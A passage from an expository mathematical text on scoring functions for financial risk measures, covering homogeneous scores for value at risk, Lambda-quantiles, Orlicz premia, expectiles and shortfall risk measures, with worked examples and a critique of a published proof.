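S(r, x) = (1{x ≤ r} − α) log r + 1{x > r} log x, for r > 0,

in which log x appears only if x exceeds a positive forecast. This score is not itself homogeneous, since rescaling adds the constant (1 − α) log c to it, but the constant is the same for every forecaster. If all outcomes are positive, an equivalent version is (1{x ≤ r} − α) log(r/x). It depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so a forecast that is 10 per cent too high receives the same penalty whether the loss is a thousand or a billion.

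The two forecasters of the median show what homogeneity settles. The table gives their total penalties over the two days.

| G(r) | Degree b | A and B, original unit | A and B, amounts divided by 100 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + r³ | none | 365 and 33 | 0.0104 and 0.0150 | B, then A |
| log r | 0 | 0.091 and 0.693 | 0.091 and 0.693 | A in both units |
| r | 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.01 and 0.015 | A in both units |
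| r² | 2 | 22 and 7.5 | 0.0022 and 0.00075 | B in both units |

Changing the unit does not change the winner under a given homogeneous score, but the winner changes from A to B somewhere between b = 1.2 and b = 1.3. The weight is proportional to rᵇ⁻¹, so a higher degree b makes errors at high forecasts count for more. Homogeneity thus reduces the choice of a function to the choice of one number, but gives no reason to prefer one number over another. Nolde and Ziegel point to degree 0 as attractive for statistical tests, citing earlier work on volatility forecasts.

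Value at risk is also cash-additive, so one could require that adding the same amount to all forecasts and outcomes leave rankings unchanged. A similar calculation shows that G must then be linear or exponential. Only the linear function also leaves rankings unchanged under a change of unit, so the pinball loss is, up to equivalence, the only score for value at risk on the whole line that meets both requirements.

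*Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* credits Patton, Nolde and Ziegel, and Fissler and Ziegel with the general principle that rankings should not change under the transformations that the functional respects.

That 2019 paper applies the principle to shifts and rescaling, where it works well, but it cannot be followed exactly for quantiles. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope*, recall that a quantile commutes with every continuous, strictly increasing transformation of the money scale, whereas the mean commutes only with shifts, rescaling and their combinations. In the example, A's error spans the interval from 10 to 12 and B's spans the interval from 1 to 4. One increasing transformation stretches the first interval enough for B to win, and another stretches the second enough for A to win.

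The family of scores follows from the same fact. If G is continuous and strictly increasing, replacing r and x in the pinball loss by G(r) and G(x) gives the score with that G. Each such score is the pinball loss on a different scale of money, so choosing G means choosing the scale on which equal errors in the same direction get equal penalties.

### A claim that homogeneous measures have homogeneous scores

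Ince, Moresco and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing elicitable risk measures*, start from the score and define the risk measure as the forecast that minimises its expected value. Their scores are products,

S(r, x) = φ(|r − x|)μ(r, x).

The function φ measures the size of the error and is convex, increasing, and zero only at zero. The factor μ lies between 0 and 1 and can weight overestimates and underestimates differently. The score is zero exactly when r = x, and it never decreases as the forecast moves away from the outcome. The pinball loss has φ(d) = d, with μ equal to α if x > r and to 1 − α if x < r.

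In this construction, if rescaling by c multiplies φ and μ by powers of c, it also multiplies the whole expected score by a power of c, so the minimiser scales with the loss and the risk measure is homogeneous. Ince and colleagues also claim the converse, that if a risk measure in their class is positively homogeneous and its score is differentiable in the forecast, then the score is homogeneous.

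Their proof begins soundly, with the two-point argument already used for the mean. Let D(r, x) be the derivative of the score with respect to the forecast, and let X take a value x below r and a value y above it, with probabilities under which D(r, X) has expected value zero. Then r is the risk of X, cr is the risk of cX, and D(cr, cX) has expected value zero too. Hence

D(cr, cx)/D(r, x) = D(cr, cy)/D(r, y).

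The common ratio does not depend on the outcome, but it may depend on r, which was fixed throughout. Ince and colleagues treat it as a function of c alone and conclude that it is a power of c. For the quantile score with G(r) = r + r³, the ratio depends on r but is the same at every outcome other than r. The score's derivative in r is (1 + 3r²)(1{x ≤ r} − α), so doubling both r and x multiplies the derivative by 13/4 = 3.25 at r = 1 and by 49/13 ≈ 3.77 at r = 2.

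This score exposes the gap but does not refute the theorem, because the score lies outside the class the theorem covers. Scores in that class have the form φ(|r − x|)μ(r, x), which never exceeds φ(|r − x|), so the penalty for an error of fixed size is bounded. Under r + r³, that penalty grows without limit as r grows.

The class is empty as defined in the February 2025 version, which also requires μ to be convex on the whole plane. A non-constant convex function on a line grows without limit in at least one direction, so a convex function on the plane with values between 0 and 1 must be constant. But μ has to be zero when r = x and positive elsewhere, so it can't be constant. Even the μ of the pinball loss isn't convex, so the convexity condition is presumably a slip.

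Without that condition, the class contains the intended examples, but the theorem is false. One counterexample is the Bregman score for the mean whose weight h is 1 everywhere except for a small, smooth bump near r = 5. Let d = |r − x|, let φ(d) = d² + d²/(1 + d), which is convex, and let μ be the score divided by φ(d), with μ = 0 when r = x. Without the bump, μ would be (1 + d)/(2(2 + d)) for d > 0, which rises from ¼ towards ½ as d grows. A sufficiently small bump leaves μ below 1 and still rising with distance, so the score belongs to the class. It elicits the mean, which is positively homogeneous, but the score itself is not homogeneous, because the bump stays at 5 when the unit of account changes.

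Under mild conditions, a homogeneous risk measure has some scoring functions that are homogeneous for positive forecasts and others that are not. To construct a homogeneous one, one can divide D by the part of the ratio that depends on the forecast and integrate the result.

### Λ-quantiles: a level that depends on the loss

Value at risk is both homogeneous and cash-additive. Λ-quantiles show that an elicitable measure can have the first property without the second. Frittelli and colleagues introduced them in 2014 so that a risk manager could demand different levels of confidence for losses of different sizes. A function Λ takes the place of the fixed level α, and the Λ-quantile is the smallest r for which

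P(X ≤ r) ≥ Λ(r).

A Λ-quantile can be positively homogeneous even if Λ jumps at zero, although Ince and colleagues write that Λ must be constant. For example, let Λ be 0.99 for negative numbers and 0.95 from zero upwards. Multiplying a number by c > 0 doesn't change its sign, so Λ(cr) = Λ(r). The condition P(cX ≤ cr) ≥ Λ(cr) is then the same as P(X ≤ r) ≥ Λ(r), so the Λ-quantile of cX is c times that of X.

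Suppose that Λ sets the confidence level at 95 per cent for positive numbers and 99 per cent for negative ones, and that a portfolio has a value at risk of 2 at the 95 per cent level and 5 at the 99 per cent level. Its Λ-quantile is 2, and doubling the portfolio doubles this to 4. Adding 10 in cash to the original portfolio lowers the two values at risk to −8 and −5. A cash-additive measure would fall from 2 to −8, but the Λ-quantile falls only to −5 because the 99 per cent level applies to negative numbers.

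This is a special case of a general result that Bellini and Liebrich prove. Under mild conditions, a Λ-quantile commutes with an increasing transformation of the money scale exactly when the transformation leaves Λ unchanged. Rescaling leaves Λ unchanged if Λ is constant on each side of zero. Λ stays unchanged under every shift only if it is constant everywhere, in which case the Λ-quantile is ordinary value at risk.

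They also show that, for a decreasing Λ, the Λ-quantile is an ordinary quantile of a mixture of the loss with a fixed distribution. In the example, one replaces the loss by zero with probability 1/26 and takes the value at risk at a level of about 95.2 per cent. Zero is the only amount that rescaling leaves unchanged, so the measure stays homogeneous. Adding a constant to the loss does not shift the zero mixed into it, so the measure is not translation invariant.

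For scoring, Bellini and Liebrich use

S(r, x) = ∫ (1{x ≤ t} − Λ(t)) dt, with t running from x to r,

which is the pinball loss if Λ is constant. They prove that it is strictly consistent for any measurable Λ, on the distributions with finite mean for which F stays below Λ up to some point and above it afterwards. The proof is the one for value at risk with Λ(t) in place of α: a wrong forecast r raises the expected score by the integral of F(t) − Λ(t) from the true value to r. If Λ is constant on each side of zero, this score is homogeneous of degree 1. Integrating with respect to an increasing function G instead of t gives further scores, as it does for quantiles.

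Without the single-crossing condition, a scoring function may not exist. Bellini and Liebrich show this for the variant of the Λ-quantile that requires P(X ≤ r) > Λ(r), when Λ increases continuously just to the right of some point a. They construct two distribution functions that rise above Λ at alternate points of a sequence descending to a, so both distributions have the value a. Their equal mixture only touches Λ at those points and lies below it in between, so its value is larger than a. The level sets are therefore not convex, and no scoring function can exist on a class that contains all three distributions. This cannot happen if Λ is constant on each side of zero, with both levels strictly between 0 and 1, because Λ then does not increase continuously on any interval.

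The natural identification function, 1{x ≤ r} − Λ(r), fails for the homogeneous example even when the loss has a continuous distribution. If P(X ≤ 0) is 0.97, the Λ-quantile is 0, but the function's expected value at r = 0 is 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02. No other identification function works on the class of all continuous distributions. Every continuous loss with P(X ≤ 0) between 0.95 and 0.99 has Λ-quantile 0, so the function's expected value at r = 0 would have to be zero for all of them. This is possible only if the function is zero at almost every outcome, but then its expected value at r = 0 is also zero for continuous losses whose Λ-quantile is not 0. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues on the equivalence of elicitability and identifiability does not apply here, because it requires the functional to be nowhere locally constant.

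## Orlicz premia: elicitable homogeneous measures on positive losses

The mean and value at risk are cash-additive. The Λ-quantile with one level for negative numbers and another for positive ones is not, but it still has a scoring function. Cash additivity is also an odd requirement for some quantities. If a debt grows by a factor of 1 or 4, multiplying that factor by 1.1 represents another year of interest at 10 per cent, but adding 10 to it has no clear meaning. Dropping cash additivity leaves three requirements: law invariance, monotonicity and positive homogeneity.

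Aygün, Bellini and Laeven (2023), in *Elicitability of Return Risk Measures*, ask which measures of this kind have a scoring function. A return risk measure, in their terminology, is a monotone and positively homogeneous measure on non-negative losses that assigns the value 1 to a certain loss of 1. If the losses stay above some positive number, every return risk measure ρ̃ comes from a cash-additive measure ρ through logarithms:

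ρ̃(X) = exp(ρ(log X)).

Multiplying X by c adds log c to log X. This raises ρ(log X) by log c and therefore multiplies ρ̃(X) = exp(ρ(log X)) by c. If ρ is the mean, ρ̃ is the geometric mean. For a loss of 1 or 4 with equal probability, the logarithms are 0 and 1.39, their average is 0.69, and the geometric mean is 2.

If ρ is expected shortfall, the result is again law-invariant, monotone and homogeneous, but no scoring function elicits it, so these three properties don't guarantee elicitability. Expected shortfall lacks convex level sets, and taking logarithms doesn't change which distributions share a value.

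### From homogeneity to a ratio

Let T be positively homogeneous, with value 1 for a certain loss of 1, and let V be an identification function for T on the class of all losses that stay between two positive bounds. For a fixed c > 0, consider the function V(cr, cx). Its expected value is zero exactly when cr = T(cX) = cT(X), that is, when r = T(X). So it identifies T as well. Since an identification function is unique up to a factor that depends on the forecast,

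V(cr, cx) = h_c(r)V(r, x).

Now take the forecast on the right to be 1 and let the scaling factor be r:

V(r, x) = V(r·1, r·(x/r)) = h_r(1)V(1, x/r) = w(r)ψ(x/r).

The identification function has the form w(r)ψ(x/r), so it depends on the outcome x only through its ratio to the forecast r. For the mean, r − x = r(1 − x/r), so w(r) = r and ψ(u) = 1 − u. For value at risk, ψ(u) = 1{u ≤ 1} − α.

The uniqueness step requires two-point distributions and their rescaled versions, which this class contains. It also requires the expected value of V to be positive exactly when the forecast is too high. Since a constant loss of 1 has risk 1, homogeneity gives a constant loss of x risk x, so ψ(1) = 0. Forecasts must be positive because the argument divides by r. The argument has not yet used monotonicity.

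The factor h_c(r) may depend on the forecast, which Ince and colleagues overlook in their proof. This does not affect the derivation here, which uses the factor only at the forecast 1 and leaves w(r) free.

Write Φ(u) = 1 − ψ(u). Then Φ(1) = 1, and T(X) is the number r that solves

E[Φ(X/r)] = 1.

Actuaries call this number an Orlicz premium. Haezendonck and Goovaerts introduced it in 1982 to price insurance. If X is the claim and r the premium, Φ(X/r) is the claim's grade, which is 1 when the claim equals the premium. The insurer sets the premium so that the average grade is 1.

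If T is monotone, Φ cannot decrease. Aygün and colleagues show this by comparing two losses. The first takes a value z below 1 or a value x₂ above 1, with probabilities chosen so that the expected value of Φ is 1, and therefore has risk 1. The second has the same probabilities but replaces x₂ with a smaller value x₁, also above 1. Since T is monotone, the second loss has risk at most 1, so the expected value of Φ is at most 1 and Φ(x₁) ≤ Φ(x₂). A similar argument works below 1.

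The table gives the premium for several choices of Φ, first for a loss of 1 or 4 and then for the same loss with 10 added.

| Φ(u) | Orlicz premium | Loss of 1 or 4 | Loss of 11 or 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Mean | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| u² | Root mean square, √E[X²] | 2.92 | 12.59 |
| ½u + ½u² | A function of mean and variance | 2.78 | 12.56 |
| 1 + log u | Geometric mean | 2.00 | 12.41 |
| (eᵘ − 1)/(e − 1) | No general formula | 2.87 | 12.59 |

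For Φ(u) = u², the equation is 8.5/r² = 1, so r = √8.5. Only the mean rises by exactly 10 when 10 is added to the loss. The combination of mean and variance in the third row has a scoring function, although the variance alone has none on any realistic class of distributions.

Multiplying ψ by a constant a > 0 does not change the premium, so Φ and 1 + a(Φ − 1) give the same one. Aygün, Bellini and Laeven (2025) prove in *Generalized Orlicz premia* that two choices of Φ give the same premium only if they are related in this way.

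### When convex level sets suffice

So far we have assumed that T has an identification function, but we can start from convex level sets instead. In general, we would then have to separate the distributions with T below t from those with T above t for every t. Because T is homogeneous, separating them at t = 1 is enough. Suppose that T(X) ≤ 1 exactly when E[Φ(X)] ≤ 1. Since T(X) ≤ r is equivalent to T(X/r) ≤ 1, T(X) ≤ r exactly when E[Φ(X/r)] ≤ 1.

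The separation requires that mixing two losses with risk at most 1 keeps the risk at most 1, and that mixing two losses with risk above 1 keeps it above 1. Both follow from rescaling. Suppose one loss has risk 2 and another has risk 3. Shrinking the second by a third gives it risk 2, so by convex level sets any mixture of the two has risk 2. Restoring the second loss to its full size cannot lower the mixture's risk, so that risk is at least 2. Enlarging the first loss by half instead shows in the same way that it is at most 3.

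The 2023 paper used this approach for return risk measures that reward diversification. A law-invariant return risk measure that is convex and has convex level sets is an Orlicz premium with a convex Φ. The paper also covers geometric convexity, a weaker condition that replaces the weighted average of two losses with their weighted geometric mean XᵃY¹⁻ᵃ. Then Φ(eᵗ) is convex in t, but Φ itself need not be convex.

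Under the geometric mean, whose Φ(u) = 1 + log u is not convex, merging contracts can raise the capital requirement. Suppose one contract costs 1 on heads and 4 on tails, and another costs 4 on heads and 1 on tails. Each has a geometric mean of 2, but together they always cost 5, so merging them raises the requirement from 4 to 5. Under the root mean square, whose Φ is convex, merging them lowers it from 5.83 to 5.

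In 2025 Aygün and colleagues removed the convexity conditions. They consider bounded, non-negative losses and a law-invariant, monotone, positively homogeneous functional with value 1 for a certain loss of 1. Such a functional is an Orlicz premium of a certain type if and only if it also has these properties:

- It has convex level sets.
- It is positive for every loss that is not identically zero.
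- If a sequence of distributions converges, the risk of the limit is never above the limit of the risks (weak lower semicontinuity).
- If a sequence of losses decreases to X, their risks converge to the risk of X (continuity from above).

The corresponding Φ is left-continuous, with Φ(u) ≤ 1 for u ≤ 1 and Φ(u) > 1 for u > 1. It grows without limit, is strictly increasing wherever it is positive, and has no jump at zero. Because Φ may jump elsewhere and skip the value 1, the premium is defined in general as the smallest r for which E[Φ(X/r)] ≤ 1.

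Value at risk fits this general definition, with Φ(u) = α + 1{u > 1}, but not the theorem, because it can be zero for a loss that is not identically zero, as the 95 per cent value at risk is for a loss that occurs with probability 3 per cent. The worst-case loss, which corresponds to α = 1, is also outside the theorem because it is not continuous from above. It has no scoring function, so an Orlicz premium under the general definition need not be elicitable. The functions Φ in the theorem always give elicitable premia because, unless the loss is identically zero, E[Φ(X/r)] is above 1 for every r below the premium and below 1 for every r above it, which is enough to construct a scoring function. Under the theorem's other conditions, convex level sets are therefore sufficient as well as necessary for elicitability.

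### The scores and their degree

By Osband's principle, the derivative of a score with respect to the forecast is an identification function times a non-negative weight. Merging that weight with w(r) into a single function k(r) gives

∂S(r, x)/∂r = k(r)(1 − Φ(x/r)),

S(r, x) = ∫ k(t)(1 − Φ(x/t)) dt, with t running from x to r.

Aygün and colleagues prove that this score is strictly consistent for every strictly increasing Φ and every positive k, provided the integrals exist. The proof is the same as for value at risk, except that the integrand is k(t)(1 − E[Φ(X/t)]). They do not show that these are the only strictly consistent scores, but Osband's principle implies this under its usual regularity conditions.

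Homogeneity of the risk measure has fixed everything except k. Suppose now that the score differences are homogeneous of degree b, so that a change of currency multiplies them all by cᵇ. Differentiating that condition with respect to r gives

c·k(cr)(1 − Φ(x/r)) = cᵇ·k(r)(1 − Φ(x/r)),

so k(cr) = cᵇ⁻¹k(r). Setting r = 1 shows that k(c) = k(1)cᵇ⁻¹. Conversely, every positive multiple of rᵇ⁻¹ gives score differences of degree b. On positive forecasts, the degree therefore determines the score up to equivalence, for every Orlicz premium and not only for quantiles.

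With k(r) = rᵇ⁻¹, substituting u = x/t turns the score into

S(r, x) = xᵇ ∫ (Φ(u) − 1)u⁻ᵇ⁻¹ du, with u running from 1 to x/r.

At degree 0 the factor xᵇ disappears and the penalty depends only on the ratio x/r. For Φ(u) = uᵖ the integral is (xᵖ/rᵖ − 1)/p − log(x/r). Dropping the terms that depend on the outcome alone leaves

S(r, x) = log r + xᵖ/(p rᵖ).

For p = 1 this is equivalent to the QLIKE score for the mean. Aygün and colleagues call the general version PQLIKE and describe it as new, but it amounts to QLIKE applied to rᵖ and xᵖ and divided by p. The case p = 2 is familiar in practice, because scoring a variance forecast r² against a squared return x² with QLIKE gives twice the PQLIKE score for the root mean square r.

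Dropping the terms that depend only on the outcome lets the score handle zero losses, which are common because many insurance policies produce no claim in a given year. At x = 0, log x is undefined, but log r + xᵖ/(p rᵖ) is defined. This does not work for the geometric mean. Its degree-0 score is ½(log(x/r))², and the geometric mean itself is zero whenever a zero loss has positive probability.

For Φ(u) = (eᵘ − 1)/(e − 1), degree 0 leads to an integral without an elementary formula, while degree −1 gives the simple score (e^(x/r)/x − e/r)/(e − 1). Simplicity is a reason to choose a degree, though not a deep one, and the choice can change how wrong forecasts are ranked. For example, the root mean square of the loss of 1 or 4 is 2.92. Under PQLIKE, the wrong forecasts 2.4 and 3.5 have expected scores of 1.613 and 1.600, so 3.5 ranks better. The score (r² − x²)², which has degree 4, is also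 strictly consistent for the root mean square, but its expected values are 63.8 and 70.3, so 2.4 ranks better.

### Comparing forecasts at every threshold

A third representation shows where such reversals come from. Aygün and colleagues write each score in the family as a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold z > 0:

S(r, x) = ∫ k(z)S_z(r, x) dz, with z running over all positive numbers.

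The elementary score S_z(r, x) is |Φ(x/z) − 1| if the threshold z lies between the forecast r and the outcome x, and zero otherwise. For the mean, suppose a buyer is offered insurance at price z and accepts if the forecast loss is above z. The elementary score is then the buyer's regret after a wrong decision, |x − z|, divided by the price.

The elementary scores of the forecasts 2.4 and 3.5 differ only at thresholds z between the two values. For Φ(u) = u² and a loss of 1 or 4 with equal probability, the expected score of 2.4 minus that of 3.5 is 8.5/z² − 1 at these thresholds. This difference is positive below 2.92 and negative above, so 3.5 is better at the lower thresholds and 2.4 at the higher ones. The overall ranking depends on the weight k(z) = zᵇ⁻¹, and a higher degree b favours 2.4 because it puts relatively more weight on the higher thresholds.

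A Murphy diagram, which Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger developed in 2016 for quantiles and expectiles, plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold z. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's at every z, that forecaster does better under every score in the family, so the ranking doesn't depend on k. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better under some choice of k.

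Aygün and colleagues tried this in a simulation. The logarithm of the outcome was normal with mean μ and standard deviation 0.2, and μ varied between cases, also with standard deviation 0.2. One forecaster knew μ, a second knew only its distribution, a third added noise to μ, and a fourth reversed the sign of μ. They ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 outcomes each, for the geometric mean and for Φ(u) = uᵖ with p = 1, 2 and 3. The forecaster who knew μ had the lowest curve throughout, as strict consistency requires. The curves of the other three crossed, so no ranking of those three holds under all scores.

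### Forecasts of either sign

Rescaling by a positive number never turns a negative forecast into a positive one. If r can be negative, the derivation has to start from the forecast −1 as well as from 1, and it produces a second function:

V(r, x) = w(r)ψ₋(x/|r|) for r < 0.

For the mean, ψ₋(u) = −1 − u, which continues the formula for positive forecasts. The two functions need not be so closely related. For the Λ-quantile with level 95 per cent for positive numbers and 99 per cent for negative ones, the derivative of the score contains 1{x ≤ r} − 0.95 when r > 0 and 1{x ≤ r} − 0.99 when r < 0.

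The weight k likewise has a separate constant on each side of zero. As with quantiles, homogeneity doesn't link these constants, so the degree no longer determines the score. For the mean, for example, a Bregman score with weight h equal to 2 for positive forecasts and 1 for negative ones has homogeneous score differences of degree 2. Squared error does too, but the two scores are not equivalent.

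Comparing a positive forecast with a negative one also requires the integral across zero to be finite. For the mean, the integrand k(t)(1 − x/t) behaves like tᵇ⁻² as t falls to zero, so the degree b must exceed 1, which allows squared error (b = 2) but excludes QLIKE (b = 0). For quantiles, any positive degree is enough.

Nolde and Ziegel suggest that risk managers may want to allow only positive forecasts, which makes the lower degrees available again. The outcome x can still be negative, as on a day when the bank makes a profit, because the score log r + x/r is defined for every x when r is positive. The expected score is log r + m/r, where m is the true mean, and if m is positive, this is smallest at r = m.

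## Expectiles: the only coherent risk measures with a scoring function

Among the Orlicz premia calculated above for a loss of 1 or 4, only the mean rises by exactly 10 when 10 is added to the loss. A coherent risk measure must have this property, called cash additivity, and must also be no higher for combined losses than the sum of its values for each loss, so that it reflects the benefit of diversification. The only law-invariant coherent measures with a scoring function are expectiles, a family that includes the mean. Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced expectiles in 1987 for regression.

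For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a loss X with a finite mean is the unique number r that solves

τE[(X − r)⁺] = (1 − τ)E[(r − X)⁺],

where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The left side is the expected amount by which the loss exceeds r, weighted by τ. The right side is the expected amount by which the loss stays below r, weighted by 1 − τ. At τ = ½ the weights are equal and r is the mean. For a loss of 1 or 4 with equal probability and τ = 0.8, the equation is

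0.8 · ½(4 − r) = 0.2 · ½(r − 1),

which gives r = 3.4.

If a bank holds capital r against a loss X, then X − r is the uncovered loss when X exceeds r, and r − X is the unused capital when X is below r. Investors call the expected gain above a threshold, divided by the expected loss below it, the omega ratio. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) gives its value at the τ-expectile as (1 − τ)/τ. In the example, capital of 3.4 leaves an expected uncovered loss of 0.3 and expected unused capital of 1.2, a ratio of ¼. Choosing τ = 0.8 therefore means requiring enough capital that the expected unused part is four times the expected uncovered loss.

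Multiplying X and r by the same positive number multiplies both sides of the equation by that number, and adding the same constant to X and r changes neither side. Expectiles are therefore positively homogeneous and cash-additive at every level. They are coherent exactly when τ is at least ½, which *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016) attributes to Bellini and colleagues. In the earlier example, two contracts each cost 1 on one side of a coin and 4 on the other, but together always cost 5. At τ = 0.8 their separate requirements add up to 6.8, so merging them lowers the total to 5, whereas at τ = 0.2 merging raises it from 3.2 to 5.

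### The scores and Patton's homogeneous family

An identification function for the τ-expectile is

V(r, x) = |1{x ≤ r} − τ|(r − x).

This is the identification function for the mean, weighted by 1 − τ if the outcome is at or below the forecast and by τ if it is above. To obtain a score, one integrates V with a weight h, starting at the outcome. The factor |1{x ≤ t} − τ| has the same value for all t between x and r, so it comes out of the integral and leaves a Bregman score:

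S(r, x) = |1{x ≤ r} − τ|(φ(x) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(x − r)), with φ convex.

Gneiting proved that, under the smoothness conditions of Savage's theorem for the mean, these are all the consistent scores for the τ-expectile. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives an asymmetric squared error. In the example with τ = 0.8, the expected error is 0.72 at the expectile (3.4), 0.9 at the worst case (4) and 1.125 at the mean.

The function φ is as free as it was for the mean, and again its second derivative must be a power of r if a change of currency is not to affect the rankings of positive forecasts. Up to equivalence, this leaves

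- φ(x) = xᵇ/(b(b − 1)) for any degree b other than 0 and 1;
- φ(x) = −log x for b = 0;
- φ(x) = x log x for b = 1.

For the mean, these are the scores that Andrew Patton introduced for volatility forecasts, where analysts compare a predicted variance with a noisy measurement such as the squared return. The family contains QLIKE at b = 0, the score x log(x/r) − x + r at b = 1 and half the squared error at b = 2. Gneiting notes that, up to a constant factor, Patton's scores are the only homogeneous Bregman scores for positive forecasts and outcomes. Rescaling x and r together doesn't change whether x ≤ r, so multiplying Patton's scores by |1{x ≤ r} − τ| gives the homogeneous scores for any other expectile.

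As they do for quantiles, Nolde and Ziegel write the expectile scores in an equivalent form that also works on days with a profit, provided the forecast is positive. For b = 0 the penalty becomes

- (1 − τ)(log r + x/r − 1) if x ≤ r;
- τ(log r + x/r − 1) − (2τ − 1)log x if x > r.

As with Orlicz premia, every consistent score for an expectile is a mixture of elementary scores, one for each threshold z. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proves this. The elementary score is τ(x − z) if the forecast is below z and the outcome x is above it, (1 − τ)(z − x) if the forecast is above z and the outcome is below it, and zero otherwise. For the insurance buyer in the earlier example, this score is a regret that, at τ = 0.8, counts each unit lost by going without insurance four times as much as each unit wasted on insurance.

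### What cash additivity and homogeneity leave

Suppose that a monotone and cash-additive measure T has an identification function V, and that the class of distributions is rich enough to make V unique up to a factor depending on the forecast. Since T(X + m) = T(X) + m, the function V(r + m, x + m) also identifies T for every constant m. The argument that gave homogeneous measures the form w(r)ψ(x/r) then works with shifts in place of rescaling, and the result is

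V(r, x) = w(r)v(x − r).

When w is positive, v is positive for outcomes below the forecast and negative for outcomes above it, so ℓ = −v is more convenient to work with. It increases with the loss because T is monotone.

If T is also homogeneous, V(cr, cx) identifies it too. At the forecast 0 this means that ℓ(cz) = k(c)ℓ(z) for every z and every c > 0. As with the quantile scores, k must be a power of c, and since ℓ never decreases, k(c) = cᵖ for some p ≥ 0. Up to a common factor,

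ℓ(z) = τzᵖ for z > 0 and ℓ(z) = −(1 − τ)|z|ᵖ for z < 0.

The risk is therefore the number r at which τE[((X − r)⁺)ᵖ] = (1 − τ)E[((r − X)⁺)ᵖ]. For p = 1 this is the expectile. For p = 0 only the probabilities that X falls above or below r matter, and for continuous distributions r is the value at risk at level τ. Other powers give other risk measures. For the loss of 1 or 4 and τ = 0.8, the risk is 4 at p = 0, about 3.82 at p = ½, 3.4 at p = 1 and 3 at p = 2.

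Statisticians call these measures Lᵖ-quantiles and label them by the power in the score, which is one higher than the power in V. *Asymptotic Properties of Generalized Shortfall Risk Measures for Heavy-tailed Risks* (2024) thus labels value at risk 1 and the expectile 2. All these measures are elicitable, and *On the Lp-quantiles for the Student t distribution* (2016) describes them as possible competitors to value at risk.

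Subadditivity eliminates most of this family because it forces ℓ to be convex. Suppose ℓ were not convex, so that ℓ((z₁ + z₂)/2) > (ℓ(z₁) + ℓ(z₂))/2 for some z₁ and z₂. Let X equal z₁ in one scenario and z₂ in another, equally likely scenario, and let Y take these values in the reverse order. In all other scenarios, let both equal a constant, chosen together with the probabilities so that E[ℓ(X)] = E[ℓ(Y)] = 0. Both losses then have risk 0. But (X + Y)/2 equals (z₁ + z₂)/2 in the first two scenarios, so E[ℓ((X + Y)/2)] > 0 and (X + Y)/2 has positive risk. By homogeneity, X + Y also has positive risk, which contradicts subadditivity.

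If p = 0, ℓ jumps at zero, so it isn't convex. Otherwise, zᵖ is convex for positive z only if p ≥ 1, and −|z|ᵖ is convex for negative z only if p ≤ 1. So p = 1, and ℓ consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. It is convex exactly when the slope on the right, τ, is at least the slope on the left, 1 − τ, which means τ ≥ ½.

A small example shows that p = 2 fails subadditivity. In three equally likely scenarios, one portfolio loses 3, 1 and 4, and another loses 1, 3 and 4. With p = 2 and τ = 0.8, each has risk 3. Together they lose 4, 4 and 8, with a risk of about 6.34, so merging them raises the required capital above the separate total of 6. Under the 0.8-expectile, each portfolio has risk 10/3 and the merged portfolio has risk 20/3, exactly the sum.

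### Shortfall risk measures

The derivation assumed an identification function. Published proofs start from weaker assumptions, and most of them pass through a family that Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied introduced in 2002. A shortfall risk measure is the smallest amount of capital m for which

E[ℓ(X − m)] ≤ 0,

where ℓ is an increasing function that measures how much the remaining loss hurts. Insurers know such measures as zero-utility premiums. The choice ℓ(z) = eᶻ − 1 gives log E[eˣ], with the loss X in the exponent, which is an entropic risk measure. It is elicitable and rewards diversification, but it isn't homogeneous: a loss of 1 or 4 has risk 3.36, while a loss of 2 or 8 has risk 7.31. Without homogeneity, there is thus one convex elicitable measure for every suitable convex ℓ.

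In 2006, Stefan Weber became the first to study risk measures with convex level sets. He showed that, under regularity conditions, a monotone and cash-additive measure is a shortfall risk measure if mixtures of acceptable positions are acceptable and mixtures of unacceptable positions are unacceptable. One of his regularity conditions requires a fixed gain a such that, for any loss, however large, a bet that either incurs the loss or wins a needs no capital once the loss is sufficiently improbable. The worst-case measure violates this condition. Weber also identified the coherent shortfall risk measures, but Ziegel points out that he did not notice that statisticians already knew them as expectiles.

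In 2015 Fabio Bellini and Valeria Bignozzi showed, under weak assumptions on the scoring function, that a monotone, cash-additive and elicitable measure is a shortfall risk measure. According to *Portfolio Optimization under Shortfall Risk Constraint* (2015), they also showed that ℓ is convex if the risk measure is. Ince and colleagues cite a converse from the same work, that a shortfall risk measure is elicitable if ℓ is left-continuous and strictly increasing on a half-line that extends past zero.

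*Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) removed Weber's extra conditions for convex risk measures. The proof constructs ℓ from bets with two outcomes. It sets ℓ(−1) = −1, where the argument −1 represents a gain of 1. For each loss z, it then finds the largest probability α of losing z at which a bet that otherwise wins 1 still needs no capital. Setting the expected value of ℓ to zero for this bet gives ℓ(z) = (1 − α)/α. Under the 0.8-expectile, for example, a bet to lose or win 1 needs no capital if the probability of losing is at most one fifth, so ℓ(1) = 4. A similar comparison fixes ℓ for other gains. Convex level sets then ensure that the expected value of the same ℓ determines whether a loss with finitely many outcomes needs capital, and a limiting argument extends this to all bounded losses.

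Without the conditions, ℓ may be infinite. For example, with the signs changed to count losses as positive, ℓ(z) = z for z ≤ 1 and infinity beyond gives the mean loss or the worst-case loss minus 1, whichever is larger. This measure has convex level sets but, like the worst case, no scoring function, because a tiny chance of losing 4 moves it from 0 to 3. Homogeneity also rules out any ℓ that becomes infinite above a positive threshold, because the threshold is a fixed amount of money that doesn't scale with the losses. The only coherent measures left are the expectiles with τ ≥ ½ and the worst case, which is not elicitable.

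| Result | Properties required | Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Monotone, cash-additive, law-invariant, convex level sets | Any loss is tolerable if rare enough, plus other regularity | Shortfall risk measure |
| Bellini and Bignozzi | Monotone, cash-additive, elicitable | Weak conditions on the scoring function | Shortfall risk measure |
| Delbaen and colleagues | Convex, law-invariant, convex level sets | None for bounded losses | Shortfall risk measure, with ℓ possibly infinite |
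| Ziegel | Coherent, law-invariant, convex level sets | Not the worst case | Expectile with τ ≥ ½ |

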